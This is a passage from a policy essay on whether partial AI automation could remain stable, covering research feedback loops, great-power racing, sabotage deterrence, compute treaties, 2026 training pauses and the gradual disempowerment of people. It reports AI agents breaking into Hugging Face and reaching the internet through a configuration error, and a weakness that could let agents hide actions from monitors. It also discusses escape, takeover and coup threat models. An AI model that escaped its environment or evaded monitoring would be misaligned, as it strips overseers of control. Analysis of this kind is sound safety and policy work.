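return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency

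The return to research is the ratio *λ*/*β*, estimated at about 1. The last number is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency (one natural-log unit). The gain in research effort therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, per point. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

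They estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when coding agents hadn't clearly made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 0.6, so AI was helping with AI research, but not enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

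The fourfold figure is Anthropic's own, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point. But the calculation could also err in the other direction. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent per point from a fourfold gain would exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If AI had made researchers twice as productive by the twelfth point and four times as productive by the sixteenth, the gain would have been 17 per cent for each of the last four points.

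Two of the economists behind the calculation work at METR, which published their plain summary of it (METR, 2026). They call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A paper by 22 researchers, published on 28 September 2026, is also tentative. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the researchers report that some extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

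If the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research were already strong, broad measures of capability should be rising faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year, which is close to the earlier pace even though AI was doing far more of the research by the end. AI may have added little so far, or it may have kept progress from slowing.

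### Acceleration in some skills only

AI could also speed up some parts of AI research without speeding up the rest. Suppose a training process has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage became free, the whole process would still cost half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call a brief speedup like this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, for example by timing a program, and less where judging an idea takes a long and expensive training run.

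Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, AI progress is more likely to speed up in a narrow set of skills, such as programming and mathematics, than across most skills. Proofs and code are quicker to check than the results of much other work. AI could therefore become far better at improving AI while remaining unable to do many ordinary jobs.

Even a narrow acceleration could be dangerous, because cyberattacks are among the easiest skills to check, since an exploit either works or doesn't. AI could become extremely capable at cyberattacks while still doing only a modest share of the world's work, and the intermediate outcome would then fail because the danger arrived before AI had automated most work. Narrow gains could also spread. AI that was good only at research might discover a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, and use it to learn the jobs it couldn't do before.

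### Consequences for stability

A broad acceleration would shorten the intermediate period. If AI capable of most work is three years of ordinary progress away from AI that can escape control or win a war, Davidson and Houlden's forecast implies a better than even chance that a company could make that progress in under a year. Safeguards, treaties and repairs to vulnerable software would all have to be ready within that year. Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that government testers saw models only before public release and could not track the ones companies used internally. They want developers to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge inside the company.

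The first company or state to automate AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one, as adherents of the dominance doctrine expect, and might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

This need not happen, even if it is technically possible. Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never pauses to understand its new systems or check that they are safe. Pausing would slow the loop, and keeping people in charge of important research decisions would slow it further.

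A ratio below 1 would not keep AI at the intermediate level. With a ratio of 0.7, software in the simple model still improves a thousandfold in 15 years, and more chips would speed that up. Progress would stop by itself only if AI reached the limits of what software can do, and Davidson and Houlden think those are probably far away. They estimate that training AI able to take over the research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in 30 years of learning, so training might become 10,000 times more efficient before AI learned as efficiently as people do. These are guesses, but it would be a lucky coincidence if the limits of software were just above the level of broad automation.

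If automation speeds up software progress a lot at first, progress would stay fast for some time even as it slowed. Suppose AI takes over the research, software progress immediately becomes eight times as fast, and *r* is 0.7. With Davidson and Houlden's other middle values, each doubling of software would take about 9 per cent longer than the last. The first year would still bring nearly four years' worth of software progress, or about two years of overall progress, not counting any new chips.

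## Would rivalry between states and companies let the intermediate level last?

A company that has automated AI research can still slow down to check its systems, and a government can order it to. But slowing down means losing ground if rivals keep going. Progress probably won't stop by itself at the intermediate level. Unless the political order can absorb ever more capable AI, that level will last only if the leading states and companies all hold back.

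### Why superpowers might race

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by the team that sorted opinion into three doctrines, examines what states would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI. As in the dominance doctrine, a state that leads when AI takes over AI research will extend its lead and can turn it into military power. A superpower that expects this has a strong reason to automate AI research first, with heavy state funding and security that only a state can provide.

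The team expects the race to end in one of three ways. The leader may gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate everyone else permanently. It may lose control of its AI, which by then would be too powerful for anyone to stop. Or a state that is falling behind may attack the leader's AI programme and start a war between great powers.

Such an attack is most likely if rivals can see how the race is going. A state that knew it was losing would also know that its chance of stopping the leader was shrinking. If progress was hard to predict, or the leader hid it well, the others might not notice in time. Openness usually helps arms control, but without an agreement it could lead to war.

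Smaller countries can do little about this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI projects by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. A smaller nuclear power could threaten to use its weapons, but it would struggle to define which AI project would justify using them, and it would have no milder step to take first. The remaining option is what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with one superpower and hopes that the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and then respects its ally's independence.

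In this model, the intermediate level is at most a stage in the race. But the model assumes that progress is fast and that governments expect superintelligence to be decisive. A government that thought its nuclear deterrent would survive would have much less to fear from coming second.

It is also unclear how far a race has begun. Amadori and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not really racing, although American companies had used talk of a race to attract money and argue for lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, but they worry that America could provoke it to start. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire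 AGI.

A technical ceiling on AI would slow the rivalry but not end it. The race model covers this case in less detail, but it still finds several dangers if AI levels off before it can automate AI research. Weaker AI might produce weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, automation might concentrate power as unemployment rises, and persuasive AI might manipulate people on a huge scale. Countries other than the superpowers would also lose diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies came to run much of their economies.

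### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues also start from the fear of losing, but they expect it to hold the leader back. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that a state could prevent this by secretly degrading the rival's training runs, attacking its data centres over the internet or bombing them. If every state expects others to sabotage a bid for dominance, none gains much by making one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

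*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the possible attacks as an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the lower steps gives the other side a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of the ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

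Critics mostly doubt that a state would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, but nothing so obvious marks the start of a bid for superintelligence. MIRI also objects that the red lines are unclear and that rivals couldn't monitor them. Satellite photographs of a data centre, for example, can't show whether a company is using the chips inside to serve customers or to develop its next model.

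AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate this difficulty. In 2026, OpenAI took about a week to find out what its own agents had done to Hugging Face. This supports the criticism, because a foreign intelligence service would usually know less about a company's systems than the company does.

Deterrence would fail if a state missed a dangerous project, and a state that mistook a harmless project for a dangerous one might start a war by attacking it. The second mistake would be especially serious at the intermediate level, because the economy would depend on the same data centres as the research. A country that lost the chips doing most of its office work would hardly see the attack as a limited strike on a research programme.

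Escalation is a further problem. MIRI notes that a state may not know whether the milder attacks will work until it tries them. If covert sabotage set a project back by only a few weeks, the attacker would have to repeat it or escalate. Even bombing a data centre leaves the researchers' ideas intact. Deterrence succeeds only if the threat makes an attack unnecessary. A state that had to attack would end up doing just what the losing state does in the race model.

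In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because they would see a rival's breakthrough as a danger to their survival. Stabilising measures could then make that impulse more predictable. This is a good reason for governments to prepare for such a crisis, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would last for decades.

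There is also little sign so far that the threat of sabotage limits how advanced AI becomes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced that AI does a growing share of their research, and China's only publicly known response has been to agree to talks. Either Beijing doesn't see this use of AI as a bid for dominance, or it doesn't think sabotage is worth the risk.

### The payoffs of racing and pausing

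Deterrence assumes that states would race if they could get away with it. Katzke and Futerman deny this because they think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. The race is more commonly seen as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. They argue that a state that races risks provoking a war and losing control of its AI, and that even if it wins, a few people at home may end up with enormous power.

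In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9, so the state need only be about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back.

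Katzke and Futerman chose these numbers to illustrate the structure, and the result depends heavily on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need 50 per cent confidence. A government that expected to keep control of its superintelligence might also value winning alone at far more than 2. If that value exceeded 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

They also describe a case in which a cautious government would race. The government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, building is the safer choice. To change its mind, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent.

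Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate the payoffs instead of choosing them. Each of two states either races or pauses. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control and both sides suffer. State *i* has an expected payoff of:

*P*(win) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

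Here *s*ᵢ is the state's own safety level and *s*ⱼ is its rival's. Each level is 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. *C* is the harm from losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and losing control is one and a half times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1.5). With moderate technological uncertainty, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 67.9 per cent of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5), or about 0.42. The table shows a state's expected payoff in each case.

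| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| **State races** | 0.42 | 0.20 |

A state does better by pausing if its rival pauses, and slightly better by racing if its rival races, so this is also a trust dilemma. Pausing is the better choice if the state is at least 30 per cent confident that its rival will pause too.

Each state would race regardless of what the other did if *C* were below about 0.76, and would pause regardless if *C* were above about 2.16. These thresholds fall to 0.23 and 1.22 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize (*W* = 0.7). States would therefore find it easier to pause if they came to believe superintelligence would not be decisive.

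When one state is ahead, restraint is harder for the other. Suppose the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, with everything else in the table's example unchanged. The leader would then pause regardless of what its rival did. The follower would do slightly better by racing, since the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

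These results depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk. Suppose a government thought racing carried only a 1 per cent risk but gave the same advantage in speed. Losing control would then have to be about 25 times as bad as winning is good before the government would join its rival in a pause. Some governments may well think human extinction is that bad, but they would also have to believe it could really happen.

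Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They point to open letters signed by leading researchers, polls in which most Americans support strict limits, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up. This is weak evidence that the people who would decide whether to race are taking the danger more seriously. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the team also work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters and polls.

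The bigger problem for the intermediate outcome is that states that pause in the model are only postponing superintelligence until it is safe, not agreeing to stay where they are. When both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.50 because one of them still wins in the end, and each is equally likely to be the winner. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states would face the choice repeatedly. They suggest that pausing may be rational only until further safety work is worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

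### Treaties and limits on computing power

A treaty restraining AI development needs a limit that inspectors can check. Most proposals limit the computation used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². For comparison, outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

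Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The cut-off is low so that a hidden cluster below it would be of little use. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit for a single training run. The draft also provides for tracking chip production and inspecting suspicious sites. As a last resort, it would let states disable a violator's AI infrastructure, which resembles MAIM but with a written rule about what justifies an attack.

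Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty, and limit a running model to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. It would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Either limit might miss the intermediate level. In November 2026 the best AI still failed at most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. A treaty that froze AI near that point could prevent broad automation, even if people kept using existing models. Aguirre's limits leave more room for automation, but also for dangerous capabilities.

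Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, the same drop will take three years. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that would make AI training more efficient. But research is much harder to police than large data centres, because many ideas can be tested on a few chips.

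Inspections also have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they help its enemies. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who think the difficulty of doing both is the main reason arms control is rare. Arms control agreements work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't spread throughout the economy.

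Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both tests. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and would stand out. Such a project would stand out less after broad automation. A country that used AI for most of its work would have many huge data centres, and some of them could switch from ordinary work to AI research without looking different from outside. Verification would then be hardest at the level the treaty was meant to preserve. However, Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could help people monitor arms control agreements.

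Carlsmith argues for restraint only to gain time to strengthen safeguards with AI's help, which avoids some of these problems. A pause of months gives rivals less time to cheat and algorithms less time to improve than a longer one would. But the pause is meant to end, so it could lengthen the intermediate period without making the level last.

All these proposals would also give up benefits. If Amodei is right about how much AI could speed up biology, a long halt would delay treatments that many people need. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute who warned that if America stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The critic cited Alibaba, a Chinese company that had announced plans to spend over $53 billion on a path to superintelligence.

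States would give up less by holding back after broad automation than before it, because people would already have AI that did most of their work. But some diseases would still be uncured, and any state that thought the next model could cure them, or win a war, would have a reason to leave an agreement to hold back.

### Pauses and accords in 2026

At least one AI company did hold back in 2026. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported Altman as saying that the company had stopped training Astra for more than two weeks and was still holding back its largest training run. He attributed this to a series of worrying research results rather than one decisive event,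 and said AI was improving faster than OpenAI's researchers had expected.

This pause delayed capability by weeks. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra in early September.

Anthropic's restrictions were narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These were the activities most likely to cause another breach. The restrictions may have slowed the next model a little, but Anthropic did not limit how capable that model could be.

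OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

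This was the closest any company came in 2026 to what Carlsmith recommends, because OpenAI used capable AI to strengthen its safeguards before resuming training. But outsiders can't yet tell how much safer the company is. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

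The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks and still compete, but not that it could stop for a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. A company that stops alone can make its own models safer, but it can't keep the rest of the industry at the same level.

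In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei tried to address this through coordination. In September the news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with him about pacing the frontier. But on its own, Anthropic committed only to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match that step. Neither company agreed to a maximum speed or capability, so the appeal did not directly limit or delay anything. The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to verify.

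The White House accord of 29 September does not limit capability either. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A good auditor might persuade a company to delay a dangerous model, but the accord does not require any company to stop at a particular level.

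The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements from late September. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it AI. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

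Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Even if both sides keep to it, it restricts how armies use AI without limiting how capable the AI becomes.

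If a company's agents escaped and attacked computers in the other country, the incident channel could still give the two governments a way to establish that the attack was an accident. That would make war by mistake less likely, which matters a good deal if each side is watching for the other to seek dominance.

Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Unlike the accord and the dialogue, these restrictions limit capability, but only China's. They may lengthen America's lead and give the United States more time for safety work. They may also push the two countries towards what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the follower races because it has little to gain from waiting.

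President Trump has resisted proposals for a real ceiling on AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, published an essay warning that people might be unable to control superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he also thinks it needs careful watching.

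## Could people lose control of society even if every AI system obeys?

Even if engineers keep every AI system within its authority and no state gains a decisive lead over the others, most people could lose control of society to those who give the AI its orders. AI that does exactly what a company's managers want may do nothing for the company's former employees, and a police force of obedient machines serves whoever commands it. The intermediate outcome requires that people control AI, but those people could be few and answer to nobody else.

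People who think most of humanity could lose power in such a world disagree about who would gain it. Power might go to governments and the owners of AI, or to a small group of plotters. It might also go to nobody in particular, if organisations gradually hand their decisions to AI systems that each do their job. Even the replacement doctrine, the most favourable of the three to the intermediate outcome, includes a risk of extreme concentration of power, according to Amadori and colleagues.

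### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. Its first premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but only under certain conditions. People steer these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't run without human work and thought, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more. In the United States, labour income equals about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

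The next premise is that competition will push people out of these roles. A company that has a person approve each decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a state will worry about falling behind its rivals. People will also stop training for work they expect AI to take over. As institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a union can't gain leverage by threatening to strike if employers don't need its members' work.

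Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people can't count on one institution to correct another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people escape poverty but depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces and how the state governs. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

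If every AI system obeys, relative disempowerment is more plausible than absolute disempowerment of everyone. A business that buys up farmland for data centres would still be serving some owner's purposes, so a few people would command the resources even if most did not. For all of humanity to lose out, the owners would have to lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues think they might, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and owners who insisted on understanding it would fall behind.

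There is no direct historical test, because no modern economy has come close to running without human workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American output as remarkably stable for over a century, while *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research in which earlier waves of technology reduced labour's share.

### Governments that live off AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future government to one that lives off oil. It argues that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those organisations' power through elections or revolt. AI that does the work removes the first reason. Surveillance and armed drones could weaken the second, at least in autocracies. Governments and companies would then put their money into data centres instead of schools.

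The comparison draws on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty or less democracy than expected. The word "curse" overstates the evidence. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and autocrats ruled both. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, therefore exaggerates when it claims that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

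Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think rulers with resource wealth build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. So rulers can use oil money to pay for good hospitals without giving citizens any say in government. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could spot a revolt early and take the benefits away once the danger had passed.

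Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and kept far more of the income.

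Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and oil supplies only about 30 per cent of state revenue, so the government still needs taxpayers. It also needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army. Good institutions can therefore manage a large windfall, but Norway's haven't been tested in a state that hardly needs its citizens' work.

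Political influence might also go to different people than in an oil state. Governments own much of the world's oil, while private companies own most of the leading AI. A government that relied on a few of these companies for its revenue would have to bargain with them. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see a shift toward an oil state's revenue mix as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

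### Coups without soldiers

Anyone who seizes a country by force needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out illegal orders, and they may refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators managed to meet and vote it down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later credited this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

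In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others later use, including military robots. Or a few insiders could have sole access to AI far better than any person at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. In all these cases the AI obeys somebody, so better techniques for controlling AI could make a coup easier.

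How soon this could happen depends on the route. Replacing an army requires capable robots, and AI is further behind at physical work than at office work, so replacing officials could come sooner. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, because AI companies reserve their strongest cybersecurity features for selected users. That keeps the features away from criminals but also means fewer people have them. The understanding between Trump and Xi that people should control major military actions wouldn't help if the person in control were planning the coup.

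Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to audit their models for hidden loyalties and share access to them among several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but also follow the spirit of the law. A robot soldier trained this way would disobey its commander when given an illegal order, which is when disobedience matters most. But the training would give little protection against a plotter who could retrain the robot.

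A coup in one country would not necessarily end the intermediate outcome as defined here. The new ruler would still face other states with nuclear weapons and AI of their own, so the world could consist of several dictatorships, none able to defeat the rest. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have made it much easier for the AI to take power.

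### When switching off costs too much

People could keep the formal right to shut AI down but be unable to exercise it. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how this might happen. Companies first give AI their emails and paperwork, then whole projects, departments and supply chains. Each step makes business faster and more complicated, so companies need more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, people lose the skills to do the work themselves. Eventually, switching AI off would take away people's livelihoods and leave a country's army outmatched.

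The paper compares dependence on AI to dependence on the power grid, which no country could shut off without immense harm. But people still control the grid. They regulate the companies that supply electricity and replace old power stations while the others keep running. A society that depends on AI could likewise stay in charge if it could correct or replace one system at a time. It would lose that ability if the only replacements came from the company that made the faulty system, or if nobody understood the work well enough to tell whether a replacement was better.

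Governments could pay to preserve the skills needed to work without AI, much as hospitals pay for emergency generators. They might require banks or ports to operate without AI for a few days each year. Companies have little reason to run such drills on their own, because a rival that skips them saves money. If AI is causing the employment gap among young people in exposed jobs, firms are already training fewer of the people who could later take over from it.

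Dependence on AI could also help the intermediate outcome last. Once AI did most work, going back would be so expensive that broad automation might continue even if most people came to dislike it.

### Power that doesn't come from work

Pensioners do little paid work but still have considerable power. They vote in large numbers, many own homes and shares, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. Votes, property and legal rights therefore don't depend directly on a person's labour, and people who stopped working because of AI would keep all three.

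This is a good reply to the idea that people lose influence as soon as employers stop needing them, but it's weaker over the long run. Today's pensioners live in a state that depends on other people's work, and human judges, clerks and police officers enforce their rights. If AI did those jobs too, the rights would depend on whoever controlled the AI. The argument about coups starts from that dependence.

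Citizens could also use AI to read every new law and government contract, to help them organise, or to argue their cases in court. Whether that balances the state's own use of AI depends on how much computing power and information each side has. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may be too complex to review without more AI. Even so, citizens who could check the government's AI with a system from an independent supplier would be better off than those who had to rely on the government's word.

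Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He borrows a military historian's image of technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval before AI had replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

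He overstates his case a little, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to protect people through laws and culture, and explain why they think such attempts could fail. But he is right that they give too little weight to organised resistance. Local opposition was already stopping American data centre projects in early 2026, when AI still did only a small share of the country's work. Resistance is likely to be most effective early, while employers and governments still need people. But it doesn't guarantee a stable outcome, because a backlash strong enough to protect people's influence could also stop broad automation or turn into violent conflict over it.

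### An illustration: wages fall from 60 to 10 per cent of income

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the arguments differ. In a hypothetical country, wages fall from 60 to 10 per cent of national income, and the rest goes to owners of capital, which includes AI. The government taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. National income stays at 100 units, and other taxes don't change.

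| | Wages are 60% of income | Wages are 10% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 24 | 4 |
| Tax on capital income | 8 | 18 |
| Total from both | 32 | 22 |
| Share of this total that comes from wages | 75% | 18% |

The government loses 10 units because it taxes wages more heavily than capital. It could recover them by raising the tax on capital income to about 31 per cent. It would also collect the original 32 units at the old rates if the economy grew by about 45 per cent, although public services might cost more by then.

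*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) studies a much smaller change of this kind in the European Union. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12 per cent larger, but the budget deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services grow with demand. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. But even with fixed services, the deficit rises if foreign investors supply the extra capital, because the income they take home escapes some taxes. A country that rented its AI from abroad could therefore have much more trouble replacing the lost revenue than one that owned it.

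Workers in the example would need the economy to grow sixfold to keep their total wages at the old level. A smaller fall in labour's share could be good for them. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages. But the share could also fall below that level, and the estimate gives no reason to think a share of 10 per cent would be good for workers. The paper also warns that democracy could suffer if workers own little of the capital.

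The effect on strikes is harder to predict, because a small share of income doesn't always mean little bargaining power. In the model that Bastani and colleagues use, every task is essential, so a walkout by all the remaining workers would stop production even if they earned only a tenth of the income. In practice, a few thousand technicians who kept the power stations running might demand almost anything and get it, while millions of former office workers would have no work to withhold. Each strike would also give employers another reason to automate the technicians' jobs.

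| View | Taxes | Strikes | Political leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | The state needs AI's output more than its citizens' work | Most strikers are easy to replace | Elections continue but change less and less |
| Intelligence curse | A few AI companies supply much of the revenue | The government has little reason to settle | Rulers share wealth only if voters or the threat of revolt force them to |
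| AI-enabled coup | The ruler can spend the revenue on automated forces | Even a general strike can't stop the police or ministries | Power belongs to whoever the AI obeys |
| Irreversible dependence | Switching off AI would destroy most of the tax base | Strikers can't restore work that people no longer know how to do | Voters can change who runs the AI but can't give it up |
| Critics' reply | Voters can raise the tax on capital | Former workers can organise as voters and consumers | Votes, property and law still count |

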